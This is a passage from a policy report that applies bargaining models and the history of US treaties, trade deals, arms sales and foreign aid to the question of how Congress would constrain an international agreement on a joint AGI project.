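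Better-informed legislators may be easier to persuade. In an earlier model, from *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1996), cooperation becomes more likely when lobbies give Congress information about a treaty, especially if the treaty would otherwise have failed. AI companies would know far better than most senators what a partner could do with a copy of a model's weights, so their support could reassure the Senate, but the deal could fail if they opposed it.

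An approaching election can also give a leader his own reasons to refuse a deal. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models voters who choose between candidates based on what they expect each to do in office. Hawks have a bargaining advantage in the model, but with such voters that advantage can lead them to reject deals that would benefit both countries. Presumably a hawk who settles everything before the election has less to offer voters afterwards. In extreme cases, hawks in the model even accept worse deals than doves would.

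### Promises that trap both leaders

A leader can create a limit without a legislature. A president who promises on television never to transfer more than 10 units to a partner will look weak or dishonest if he later transfers 15. Political scientists call the resulting loss of support an audience cost. They usually treat such promises as a way of showing the other side how determined a leader is. Tarar and Leventoǧlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, show that public promises can bring leverage even when the other side already knows this, because they change which deals a leader can accept without losing support.

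The other leader can do the same. If the partner's prime minister has promised her voters at least 20 units, any deal requires one of the two leaders to break a promise, and both may prefer no deal. In Tarar and Leventoǧlu's model of crises, war becomes possible once both sides have committed themselves in public. For joint technology projects, which they did not model, the equivalent would be two countries that keep building AGI separately although both would rather have built it together.

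This assumes that voters punish leaders who back down. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) challenges that assumption and tests how leaders can compromise without losing approval or damaging their reputations. If they can do so easily, a public promise gives them less leverage but is also easier to abandon.

### Legislators who hold out for a better deal

In most of these models, a legislature matters only if it would rather have no agreement than the one the negotiators would otherwise reach. In Humphreys's model, a ratifier can matter even though everyone prefers any deal to none. Two negotiators take turns making offers, and the ratifier has to approve whatever they agree on. If she refuses, the talks continue with an offer from the other side, so she may reject a deal she likes because she expects a better one in the next round. By Putnam's logic she should make no difference, because her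 win-set includes every possible agreement. But Putnam suggests in a footnote that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge may have been holding out for a better deal when he opposed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919.

Her influence depends on her patience. Suppose that the negotiators are dividing a dollar, and let δ (delta) be what a dollar in the next round is worth to someone today, so that a δ of 0.8 means 80 cents. Without a ratifier, the first negotiator offers the second

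δ₂(1 − δ₁) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the values for the two negotiators. If δ₁ is 0.9 and δ₂ is 0.8, the offer is 29 cents. Now add a ratifier who receives a small part of whatever the second negotiator gets. If she is more patient than he is, her δ replaces his in the formula, as if the first negotiator were bargaining with her directly. With a δ of 0.95, she raises the offer to 66 cents. If she is less patient than he is, or has no stake in his share, she has no effect.

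A president in his last year might badly want an AGI agreement before he leaves office, while a senator with five years left has time to wait. The Senate could then win the United States much better terms even if every senator thought the project worthwhile. In the model, though, the dollar is still there after each refusal, whereas an AGI partner might use the delay to make a deal with someone else or push ahead with its own program.

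Humphreys also finds that a ratifier can leave both negotiators worse off when they are very impatient and have little room to shift gains from one to the other. In his example, the negotiators want the same thing on one of two issues and the ratifier wants the opposite. To satisfy her, the second negotiator concedes on that issue, which lowers the first's payoff from 9 to 8.3 and his own from 10 to 9.7. Congress could similarly leave both governments worse off under an AGI agreement by insisting that the data centers go to particular states, when both would prefer to build wherever electricity is cheapest.

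Whether a president benefits from disagreeing with Congress depends on the issue. Suppose he and an ally disagree about money but both want strict safety rules. He gets better terms if Congress is stingier than he is, but his position is weaker if Congress dislikes the safety rules, because the ally can then win votes in Washington by relaxing the rules instead of asking for less money.

### Why a two-thirds rule can raise the price

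A foreign government can look for the legislators whose votes require the smallest concessions. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo (2024) model two groups that bargain over a fixed surplus, each with its own rule for how many members must approve the deal. In their model, a group's total share rises with the majority it requires but does not depend on the group's size.

The Marriner S. Eccles Institute's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* uses an imaginary treaty between the United States and Canada to explain why a stricter voting rule can win a group better terms. If a simple majority of senators were enough, Canada could propose a treaty that was good for only 26 states. Because the Senate requires two-thirds, Canada has to satisfy 34 states and concede more in total. Sethi and Yoo find that delegation, by contrast, lowers the group's total share and makes the division within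 the group less equal. When a small committee shapes the deal, members outside it know they cannot get one designed for them, so they accept less.

In 1944 the United States and Mexico agreed on how to share the water of three rivers. Mexico received more water from the Colorado, which mostly California farmers used, and gave up water from the Rio Grande that only Texas could use. Tom Connally of Texas chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which handled important parts of the negotiation. This may have helped Mexico to favor Texas at California's expense, but the treaty still needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico could go. The case illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because nobody knows what Mexico would have offered under another rule.

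An ally that wanted access to an American AGI system could offer to build chip factories in the United States and choose which states got them. If ratification required two-thirds of the Senate rather than a simple majority, the ally would have to spread the factories across more states. In the model, the surplus is fixed, and a stricter rule gives the group a larger part of it. Putnam's figure shows that the same rule can block a deal when some legislators would rather have none. The Senate's threshold could therefore raise the American share of some agreements and prevent others.

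The result also depends on whom the executive answers to. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, finds that a limit at home helps a nationally elected president. As Humphreys describes the model, such a president gains from everything the country receives, whereas a prime minister cares especially about his own constituency, and a limit can harm him. Humphreys adds that a limit does this only because the legislators in the model get something if they refuse the deal. Legislators in an AGI negotiation would be in the same position whenever they thought their country could do well alone.

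### Evidence from trade talks

Much of the evidence comes from trade between the United States and Europe, because European negotiators have to satisfy several governments at once. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000), in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*, argue that the European Union often succeeded against the United States because its unusual institutions strengthened its negotiators. This fits the conjecture, since a negotiator who answers to many governments can refuse a demand more convincingly. However, Europe's large market would also give it bargaining power, so its successes alone do not show that the institutions were responsible.

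A change of rules in the middle of a negotiation gives a cleaner comparison. *Divided but United*, Sophie Meunier's study of farm talks in the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations, follows the Blair House agreement that American and European negotiators reached in 1992. Most European member states supported it, but France did not. The member states then restored their veto and tightened their control over the European Commission, which negotiated for them. The two sides eventually renegotiated the agreement on terms that favored France.

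The new rules are a plausible cause, because the countries and the issue had stayed the same. The case also resembles Humphreys's model, because European governments reopened a finished deal and got a better one. But it is a single case, and France probably could not have won these terms if the Americans had been willing to let the wider trade round collapse.

Such studies may make limits look more useful than they are. Researchers can compare the terms of agreements that were reached, but a government that expects to lose the vote at home may never start negotiating. Carter's complaint about treaties that never come up suggests there are many such cases, but nobody has a good count.

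### When Congress would help or sink an AGI project

No one has tested the conjecture on a joint AGI project, so the conditions below are inferences from the models and from the cases in trade and diplomacy.

| | The United States gets a larger share | There is no project |
|---|---|---|
| The transfer ceiling | Above the partner's minimum but below what the partner would otherwise get | Below the partner's minimum |
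| The president's knowledge of Congress | He can count the votes before he signs | He learns what Congress will accept when it votes |
| The partner's beliefs | It can see the limit, for example in a law | It thinks the president is bluffing and holds out |
| The partner's own legislature | It would accept a small transfer | It demands more than Congress allows |
| Public promises | Only the president makes one | Both leaders make promises that cannot both be kept |
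| After a rejection | The partner returns with a better offer | The partner turns to another country or builds alone |

Limits on cash come closest to meeting the conditions under which a limit helps a negotiator. An appropriation has a dollar figure that a partner can read, and a president can ask congressional leaders about it before signing. A partner with a compliant legislature and little to contribute would probably have to accept the American figure. A country that supplies essential chips or machines has a better alternative to a deal, and its parliament may set its own limit.

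Model weights and votes are more dangerous to bargain over. Congress has no record of voting on AGI transfers, and one security breach or one impressive new model could change many senators' minds. Much of the information they would need might also be secret. The president would have to guess what could pass, and a partner that doubted his guess might wait for better terms. A year's delay in a trade dispute means a year of lost trade, but in a race to build AGI, one country might finish alone in that time.

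Even a limit that improves the leading state's terms adds a risk that the deal fails. With a ceiling of 10 in the worked example, the leading state gets 85 if the deal passes, compared with 75 under an equal split, but only 60 if it fails. On average, the limit benefits the leading state only if the chance of failure is below 40 percent.

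## US approval routes, and how long their promises last

A president could offer a partner the same transfer in several legal forms, and each form gives different people the power to refuse it. The table compares six of these forms. The fourth column is inferred from ordinary practice, because nobody has used any of them for an AGI project.

| Route | Vote needed | Who can block it | What it could give AGI partners | How it can end |
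|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | 34 senators, if all 100 vote; Senate leaders, by never holding a vote | Votes in governance and other long-term commitments; money only with a separate appropriation | The president withdraws, or Congress passes a conflicting law |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both chambers, usually after 60 senators agree to end debate | Either chamber; the president | Anything Congress can legislate on, including money and export permission | Congress repeals the law; the president may claim the power to withdraw |
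| Sole executive agreement | None | The president; Congress, by passing a law | Only what the president controls himself, such as some classified information | Any later president withdraws |
| Annual appropriation | The same as for other laws, every year | Either chamber; the president | Cash and subsidized computing | Congress does not renew it |
| Export license | None | The Commerce or State Department; Congress, by passing a law | Chips, technical knowledge and possibly model weights | The department revokes it, but the partner keeps what has already arrived |
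| Civil nuclear cooperation ("123") agreement | None, if it meets conditions set by law | Congress, by passing a resolution that the president can veto | Nuclear technology only, though Congress could copy the procedure for AI | Either side ends it; the United States can demand some items back |

Thirty-four senators can defeat a treaty, but the same number can also save an export license by sustaining the president's veto of a law against it. In the worked example, if the 34 senators most favorable to the project have a λ (the weight on each unit sent abroad) of 1.75 or less, but getting the 67 votes needed for a treaty requires senators with a λ as high as 3.5, the same Senate would allow a transfer of 20 by license and only 10 by treaty.

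### Treaties and ordinary laws

Presidents now send the Senate few treaties. Barack Obama submitted 38 in eight years, and the Senate approved 15 of them in that time, according to Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?* In August 2026, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* listed only one for the Congress that began in January 2025, a legal-assistance treaty with the United Arab Emirates dated six days before Donald Trump returned to office.

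Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022) attributes the Senate's frequent failure to reach a two-thirds majority on major treaties to political polarization. But even a treaty with hardly any opposition can take years. The Senate received a tax treaty with Chile in 2012, and its Foreign Relations Committee endorsed it four times by near-unanimous votes. The full Senate approved it in 2023, by 95 votes to 2. A partner that had paused its own AI program could not wait that long.

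The Senate can also amend a treaty before voting on it, according to *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff. Partners might therefore have to either accept changes they did not negotiate or start again.

A congressional-executive agreement avoids the two-thirds rule. The president negotiates it, and both chambers approve it by passing a law, in advance or afterwards. All 16 comprehensive free trade agreements that the United States entered into between 1985 and 2020 took this form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025).

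Legal scholars generally accept that Congress can approve trade agreements by simple majorities in both houses, because the Constitution gives it power over foreign commerce. An agreement to send partners chips or money could probably rest on Congress's powers too. An agreement that gave foreign governments votes over an American AI system would be easier to challenge as a treaty requiring the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, though the courts might decline to rule. A federal appeals court dismissed a claim that the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) needed the Senate's consent as a treaty, calling the issue a political question.

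A bill needs only a simple majority in each chamber to pass, but for most bills, 60 senators must first agree to end debate. Either chamber can also change the text. A deal that a partner has signed could therefore have majority support in Congress and still be blocked or changed.

### How trade deals got a guaranteed vote

Congress removed both obstacles for trade agreements after the Kennedy Round failure over the American Selling Price. Putnam presents that failure as involuntary defection, but Congress had warned the president with a 1966 resolution instructing his administration not to negotiate non-tariff commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy*. Johnson ignored the resolution, and Congress then declined to change the law.

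Other countries remembered the episode for decades. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the reversal had upset the balance of the deal (openparliament.ca, 2013).

The president's authority to cut tariffs expired in 1967, and Congress did not renew it for seven years. When Congress took up the question again, the Senate Finance Committee reported that trading partners were unwilling to negotiate without some assurance that Congress would consider the results within a definite time. The Trade Act of 1974 gave them that assurance through a procedure later called fast track, which limited the time for committee work and floor debate and banned amendments. In return, the president had to consult the relevant committees during the talks, notify Congress 90 days before signing and accept ten of its members as advisers to the American delegation. Congress used these rules in 1979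 to approve the results of the next round of talks.

Fast track guarantees a vote in Congress, but the president can still lose it. Congress approved 15 of the 16 free trade agreements under fast track, though presidents decide which agreements to submit. Obama signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact with eleven other countries, in 2016 and never sent it to Congress, where it lacked the votes.

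A similar rule would help an AGI agreement more than most. Partners would know when to expect an answer, and legislators could not cut the transfer after the partners' own parliaments had approved the original terms. But fast track covers only trade, and it lapsed in July 2021. Appleton points out in *Reciprocal in Name Only* that the Trump administration has not asked Congress to renew it. The last renewal passed the House by 218 votes to 206, so an extension to AI would be far from certain.

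### Promises that need no vote

Presidents have increasingly made trade deals without asking Congress to approve them, including with Japan and Taiwan in 2023 and with Britain and the European Union in 2025. These deals often rest on a mix of the president's own powers and powers Congress has delegated to agencies. Some members of Congress dispute their legality.

The president can use a sole executive agreement only for obligations that he can meet under his own constitutional authority, according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* (2020). Recent examples in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) include a security agreement with Ukraine and agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information. An AGI project would need agreements like those with Italy and Estonia before it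 could share secret designs with partners, but it could not get cash through a sole executive agreement.

Presidents can also make political commitments that are not legally binding. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) finds that these increasingly overshadow both treaties and binding executive agreements. *International Commitments* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit, counted 311 agreements and significant nonbinding instruments that the State Department reported to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025. *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis, 2026) notes that 88 of these were nonbinding. The Senate received three treaty submissions in the same 18 months.

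Congress often learns of these commitments late. The State Department missed its reporting deadline for nearly a third of the 311, and Congress heard about one agreement almost five months after officials concluded it. The law does not require reports on nonbinding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. If those agencies ran the AGI project, they could make promises to partners that few legislators knew about. This would avoid a vote at the start, but Congress would still get a vote once the project needed money.

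An export license can be granted and reversed just as quickly. The Trump administration announced a ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed the sales a few months later, and in December said it would permit sales of the far more powerful H200 (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Policy toward an ally might be steadier than policy toward a rival like China.

Congress can take export decisions away from an agency. In a defense law for fiscal year 1999, Congress reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department. A 2026 bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review some chip exports.

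The procedure for nuclear cooperation gives partners a reason to accept safeguards. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets conditions to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. An agreement that meets them all goes before Congress for 90 days of continuous session and then takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. Any other agreement takes effect only if Congress votes to approve it. If Congress wrote a similar law for AI, a partner could spare the president a difficult vote in Congress by accepting strict security rules.

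### Arms sales and informal holds

Arms exports provide the best record of how Congress acts when a transfer goes ahead unless Congress objects. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress 30 days before concluding a sale of major defense equipment worth at least $14 million, or of other defense articles or services worth at least $50 million. For NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, the notice period is 15 days and the thresholds are higher, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024). To stop a sale, Congress must pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto.

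A 1974 law originally gave Congress a stronger power, letting the two chambers block a sale with a resolution that did not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a legislative veto in an immigration case, and Congress switched to joint resolutions in 1986.

Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval, by Khawam's count, and none has blocked a sale. Congress has seriously tried less often than that count suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists 274 resolutions, of which about 60 date from a single day in September 1976. Committees released only three of the 172 that used the older procedure. One resolution became law, in 1985, and led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan.

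The more serious attempts to block sales changed what the president sold or what he had to promise. In 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 against a sale of radar planes and other equipment to Saudi Arabia. Reagan then gave Congress written commitments, and the Senate rejected the resolution to block the sale by 52 votes to 48. Congress later required him to certify, before the planes were delivered, that these commitments had been met.

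In 1986 both chambers voted by large majorities against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Reagan vetoed the resolution but dropped the most controversial item, the portable Stinger anti-aircraft missile, and his veto survived by a single vote. The Trump administration conceded less in 2019, when it declared an emergency to push through 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan without the usual wait. Congress passed three resolutions against them, Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him.

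Most of the bargaining takes place before Congress receives formal notice of a sale. The State Department confidentially tells the House and Senate foreign affairs committees about a planned sale, usually 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. If the chair or senior minority member of either committee places a hold on the sale, the department generally does not go ahead. Any one of these four legislators can therefore delay a sale, while Congress as a whole would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to stop it.

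Khawam argues that the custom survives because both branches benefit. The administration avoids a public fight that could embarrass the buyer, and Congress gets a say without having to vote on every sale. But a hold has no legal force. In February 2025 the Trump administration bypassed one to send Congress formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

The fact that Congress has not blocked arms sales is weak evidence that it would allow AGI transfers. Its objections have changed the timing and contents of some sales and may have kept presidents from proposing others, which nobody can count. If AGI transfers went through a similar review, the president could learn what Congress would accept before he signed anything. But the partner would not see his confidential exchange with Congress, and might suspect him of inventing a hold to get better terms.

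Permission to buy something is also separate from the money to pay for it. In March 2016 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected an attempt to force a vote on blocking the sale of eight F-16 fighters to Pakistan. Members of Congress still objected to subsidizing the purchase with American military aid, so the State Department told Pakistan to use its own funds. The offer expired before Pakistan accepted it. An AGI partner could likewise hold a license for chips that it could not afford without an American subsidy.

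### Why promises outlast some presidents and not others

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran needed much less support in Congress than a treaty. It was a nonbinding political commitment under which Iran restricted its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution against it, two short of the 60 needed to end debate. The agreement therefore survived with the support of 42 senators, while a treaty would have required 67.

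President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, less than two and a half years after the sanctions relief began. As Hollis explains, a government can usually end a nonbinding commitment such as this one at once and without legal penalty. By then, Iran had already shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and dismantled thousands of centrifuges. A partner that closed its own AI program in return for years of American payments would take a similar risk.

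The United States has been just as inconsistent on climate. It left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Its emissions pledge under the agreement was also nonbinding (Cato Institute, *Congress Can’t Police Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About*). A Senate bill with 23 Republican cosponsors would require the Senate's consent to join or rejoin any climate agreement (AIP, *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026*, 2026).

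Agreements that Congress approved have lasted longer. Of the 16 free trade agreements, 14 are still in force, and newer agreements replaced the other two. Congress's approval may not be the reason, since presidents tend to submit deals that already have broad support. An agreement can remain in force while one side disregards much of it. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed new tariffs on Canada, Mexico and South Korea despite US trade agreements with all three.

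A Senate vote does not fully bind a later president either. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate, and lawyers disagree about whether a president may leave a trade agreement without Congress. Congress can try to prevent such withdrawals, as it did in 2023 when it barred the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could put a similar clause in a law approving an AGI project, though the courts might not enforce it, and a later Congress could still refuse to fund the transfers.

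A president can avoid a hard vote by making some promises with almost no support in Congress. Few legislators then have a stake in keeping those promises, so the next president may be able to abandon them easily.

### What an unreliable promise is worth

In the worked example, the partner needs a transfer of at least 5, and a legislature with a λ of 3.5 will approve at most 10. Suppose that the leading state pays the 10 units over ten years, one each year, and that after each payment there is a fixed chance, p, that the payments stop for good. Leaving interest aside, the partner can expect to receive

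1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)⁹ = [1 − (1 − p)¹⁰] / p.

If the transfers have a 10 percent chance of stopping each year, the promise of 10 is worth about 6.5, and the partner still accepts. At 25 percent it is worth about 3.8, and the partner refuses a deal the legislature would have approved. The partner accepts only if the yearly chance is below about 17 percent.

To offset a 25 percent risk, the leading state would have to promise about 13.2 units, which is above the ceiling. A legislator who also expected the payments to stop early might count their cost as only 5 units and vote for them. But opponents would quote the full 13.2, and she would have to defend that figure to voters.

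The risk probably varies from year to year, because reversals often follow a change of president. Suppose payments are safe during a presidential term but have a 50 percent chance of stopping when the next term begins. If the first payment comes in the first year of a term, the promise is worth 6.5, the same as with a steady 10 percent risk. If it comes in the last year, the promise is worth about 4.1, and the partner refuses. A president hurrying to sign before leaving office may therefore be the least able to make an offer the partner will accept.

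All these figures are based on the assumption that the partner cannot go back to its own program. If it could restart the moment payments stopped, and do as well as if it had never joined, it would lose nothing by joining and would accept even at 25 percent. Iran rebuilt much of what it had given up, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to a higher level than before the agreement. An AI program that had been closed for five years would be much harder to revive, because its competitors would have kept improving.

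Faster payment would also help. At a 25 percent risk, 10 units paid over five years instead of ten years are worth about 6.1 to the partner, enough for it to accept. But legislators would then have to worry that the partner might leave once it had the money.

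## Cash for foreign partners: Congress and the voters

The transfer ceiling of 10 in the worked example was an assumption. For cash, the closest guide to the real ceiling is foreign aid, which also sends American taxpayers' money to people who cannot vote in American elections. The comparison is imperfect because most aid goes to countries far poorer than the likely members of an AGI project, and the United States seldom gets anything as concrete as a supply of chips in return.

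### What voters think aid costs

In February 2025 KFF, a health policy research organization, asked American adults what share of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. The average guess was 26 percent, but the true figure is about 1 percent. The share who said the country spent too much on aid fell from 58 percent to 34 percent after respondents heard the true figure. Half of Republicans still thought it was too much, compared with 15 percent of Democrats, according to CIDRAP's *KFF poll reveals support for USAID, misconceptions on aid for global health*.

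People may answer differently just after an interviewer corrects them, but the public as a whole does not seem to learn. The Institute for Governance and Civics (2026) at Florida State University found that as early as 1963, large majorities in both parties believed foreign aid took more than 10 percent of the federal budget. A president who relied on telling voters the true cost of a transfer would have to keep repeating it.

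The institute's respondents preferred to spend about 10 percent of the budget on aid, or roughly $700 billion a year. But someone who thinks aid takes a quarter of the budget and would prefer a tenth wants a deep cut. The same confusion about current spending may affect a more hopeful result from the University of Maryland. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Foreign Aid 2025*, 89 percent of Americans, including 84 percent of Republicans, said the country should spend at least 1 percent of its budget on aid. That is hard to reconcile with KFF's finding that a third think 1 percent is too much, unless many of the 89 percent didn't know that the figure they named was above the current one.

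The most favorable numbers come from a survey of 2,022 voters by the polling firm Echelon Insights for the Rockefeller Foundation, which funds development work. The foundation's *An American Perspective on Foreign Aid* (2026) reports that 78 percent would keep or raise aid spending after learning that it had been 1 percent of the budget. Citizen Digital's *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign development aid* reports that support for aid rose from 54 to 70 percent overall, and to 58 percent among Republicans. However, the pollsters had also told people what aid had accomplished, and in a real debate voters would hear from opponents too.

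Correcting voters' beliefs about the cost of aid works because the true cost is so small. It would work less well for a large AGI transfer, since a payment of $70 billion a year would add about another 1 percent of the budget to aid spending. Of these surveys, only the Echelon poll tested such an increase, and seven in ten respondents said they would support spending 2 percent, according to Echelon Insights and The Rockefeller Foundation. Those voters were thinking of disaster relief and disease prevention, and might be less willing to send the money to Japan or the Netherlands.

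Support for ordinary aid varies only modestly with its purpose. In the Program for Public Consultation's *New Survey on Foreign Aid Finds Large Bipartisan Majorities Oppose Deep Cuts*, 67 percent of respondents wanted to keep or increase spending on education abroad and 64 percent on global health, compared with 56 percent for economic development. Only 8 to 14 percent wanted to eliminate any given program.

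Where the money ends up may matter more. *Foreign Policy as Pork-barrel Spending* reports a survey experiment in which some Americans were told that aid would bring business to their area, as it can when recipients have to spend it on American goods. People were more likely to support an increase in aid when it would create local business, and more strongly opposed to cuts that would reduce it. They also thought better of a senator who had tried to win such money for their state. A legislator therefore has a reason to vote for a transfer that most of the country dislikes if some of the money comes back to her voters.

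### How legislators vote on aid

Milner and Tingley (2010), in *The Political Economy of U.S. Foreign Aid*, analyzed U.S. House votes from 1979 to 2003 on measures that would have raised or lowered aid. They found that the economy of a member's district and the member's left-right position both helped predict the vote.

Milner and Tingley draw the economic part of their explanation from trade theory. According to the Stolper–Samuelson theorem, trade benefits the owners of whatever a country has in abundance and harms the owners of whatever it lacks. In the United States, this means that investors and highly skilled workers gain, while less skilled workers lose. If aid helps to open foreign markets to American goods, it should divide people similarly, and members of Congress should vote according to which group is larger in their districts. Milner and Tingley found that this theory, together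 with ideology, helps to explain the votes.

In a second study, *Who Supports Global Economic Engagement?*, Milner and Tingley compared votes on aid with votes on trade from 1979 to 2004. Domestic economic interests affected both about equally, but ideology mattered more for aid. The president's foreign policy concerns influenced votes on trade but not on economic aid. Aid and trade also drew support from different constituencies.

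If the pattern still holds, a president who defended a payment for an AGI project as vital to relations with an ally would be using an argument that has moved few votes on economic aid. He also could not assume that legislators who support selling chips to partners would vote to send them cash. But the data end in 2004, before Donald Trump changed what many Republicans think about trade and aid. They are also less informative about military payments, which Congress has recently treated more favorably than other kinds.

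### The Marshall Plan

Congress has approved one cash transfer on the scale that an AGI project might need. Between 1948 and 1951, it provided about $13 billion to rebuild Western Europe under the Marshall Plan. This was roughly 1 percent of American GDP each year, equivalent to about $300 billion a year today. The Senate passed the plan by 69 to 17 and the House by 329 to 74, although Republicans controlled both chambers and the president, Harry Truman, was a Democrat facing an election.

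Fear of the Soviet Union was probably the main reason. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, while Congress was considering the plan, and seemed to have a chance of winning the Italian election in April. These events lowered legislators' estimate of what the country would have without a deal. In the worked example, if that estimate fell from 60 to 40, a legislator with a λ of 3.5 would accept a transfer of almost 16, up from 10.

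The administration also worked hard to win votes. Truman let the plan be named after Marshall, a general whom both parties admired. He gave Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, a large part in shaping it. At Vandenberg's urging, a new agency led by a car company executive ran the program, which reassured members of Congress who distrusted the State Department. American farms and factories supplied most of the goods that Europe bought with the money, and the law required American ships to carry at least half of the goods shipped from the United States.

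Even so, Congress authorized money for only one year, although Truman had asked for $17 billion over a little more than four, and the administration had to come back for more. Two months later the House voted to make the first twelve months' money last for fifteen, and Vandenberg had to fight to reverse most of this cut. European governments received most of what Truman had proposed, but Congress never promised it to them in advance.

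### Climate and IMF promises

The Senate publicly stated its limits on climate agreements before the negotiators met. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Chuck Hagel and Robert Byrd, whom Carter had sent to see the Germans in 1978. In the resolution, the Senate advised President Clinton not to sign a climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that required rich countries to cut emissions unless developing countries also took on commitments in the same period.

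The resolution concerned how to divide a burden and involved no transfer of money. Senators objected that the United States would carry the burden while competitors such as China did not, and the same objection would apply to many transfers. Everyone at the Kyoto climate conference that December knew about the vote. According to the Schelling conjecture, this should have strengthened the American negotiators' position. But developing countries still refused to accept limits, because the least they would settle for was more than the Senate would give. Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

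Presidents promised money to the Green Climate Fund before securing it. The fund helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. Barack Obama pledged $3 billion in 2014. He paid $1 billion from a general State Department account, half of it three days before he left office, and Trump stopped the payments. Joe Biden paid another $1 billion in 2023 and pledged $3 billion more, which Trump canceled in 2025 along with the unpaid part of Obama's pledge. By then, the fund had received $2 billion of the $6 billion promised.

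Both branches contributed to the shortfall. Trump refused to pay, but Congress had never set aside money for the fund by name. Even in 2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers, it left out the money Biden had requested. Support for this kind of spending remains thin in the House. Its 2027 spending bill cut climate programs, though members rejected an amendment to end funding for one of the few environmental programs left in it (Picon 2026, *House OKs State Department spending bill with climate cuts*).

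Congress can hold up a deal that costs the United States almost nothing, as it did with a reform of the International Monetary Fund. In 2010 the fund's members agreed to double its permanent resources and move about 6 percent of the shares that determine voting power to emerging economies such as China. The United States would keep its veto, and its total commitment would hardly change because it would move about $63 billion from an existing credit line into its permanent contribution. The reform could not take effect without American approval, which Congress did not give until December 2015, more than three years after the members' target date.

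During those five years, few legislators had anything to gain from voting for the reform, and some saw it as something to trade. In 2014 House Republicans were willing to consider it in return for a delay to new tax rules on political nonprofits. Meanwhile, China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and Britain and Germany joined it. China had other reasons for wanting its own bank, but Congress's delay made its complaints about the old institutions more convincing. Partners in an AGI project might similarly set up a rival project if Congress took years to approve their votes on a governing board.

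### Cuts that began in the White House

In the IMF case, the president wanted to keep a promise and Congress resisted. Since 2025 the White House has usually been more hostile than Congress to sending money abroad. Trump froze most foreign aid at the start of his second term and then largely shut down the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the main American aid agency since 1961. The Daily Herald reported that he moved its core functions to the State Department.

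Congress had not voted to close USAID, but it later accepted the closure. It cut funding for the agency's operating expenses from $1.57 billion in 2025 to $112 million in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026).

Congress also cancelled some of the money it had already approved, which is called a rescission. In July 2025, at Trump's request, it took back about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting. Foreign programs and the State Department lost $7.9 billion of this, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs* (2026). The Senate vote was 51 to 48, and the final House vote was 216 to 213. A special procedure lets the Senate approve such requests by a simple majority, so a transfer that needed 60 senators to pass could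 lose its funding with 51. But the Senate protected $400 million for HIV programs.

A month later Trump canceled $4.9 billion more without a vote. Under a 1974 law, a president can ask Congress to cancel funds and withhold them for 45 days while it decides. If Congress does not agree, he has to release the money. But many funds expire when the fiscal year ends on September 30, so a request in late August lets them lapse before the 45 days are over. The Center for Global Development's *The Pocket Rescission Gambit* explains this maneuver, and PBS's *Trump blocks $4.9B in foreign aid Congress OK'd* reports that no president had used it since 1977. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called canceling funds without Congress's approval "a clear violation of the law", according to The Fiscal Times' *Trump’s $4.9 Billion ‘Pocket Rescission’ Sets Up Congressional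 Clash* (2025).

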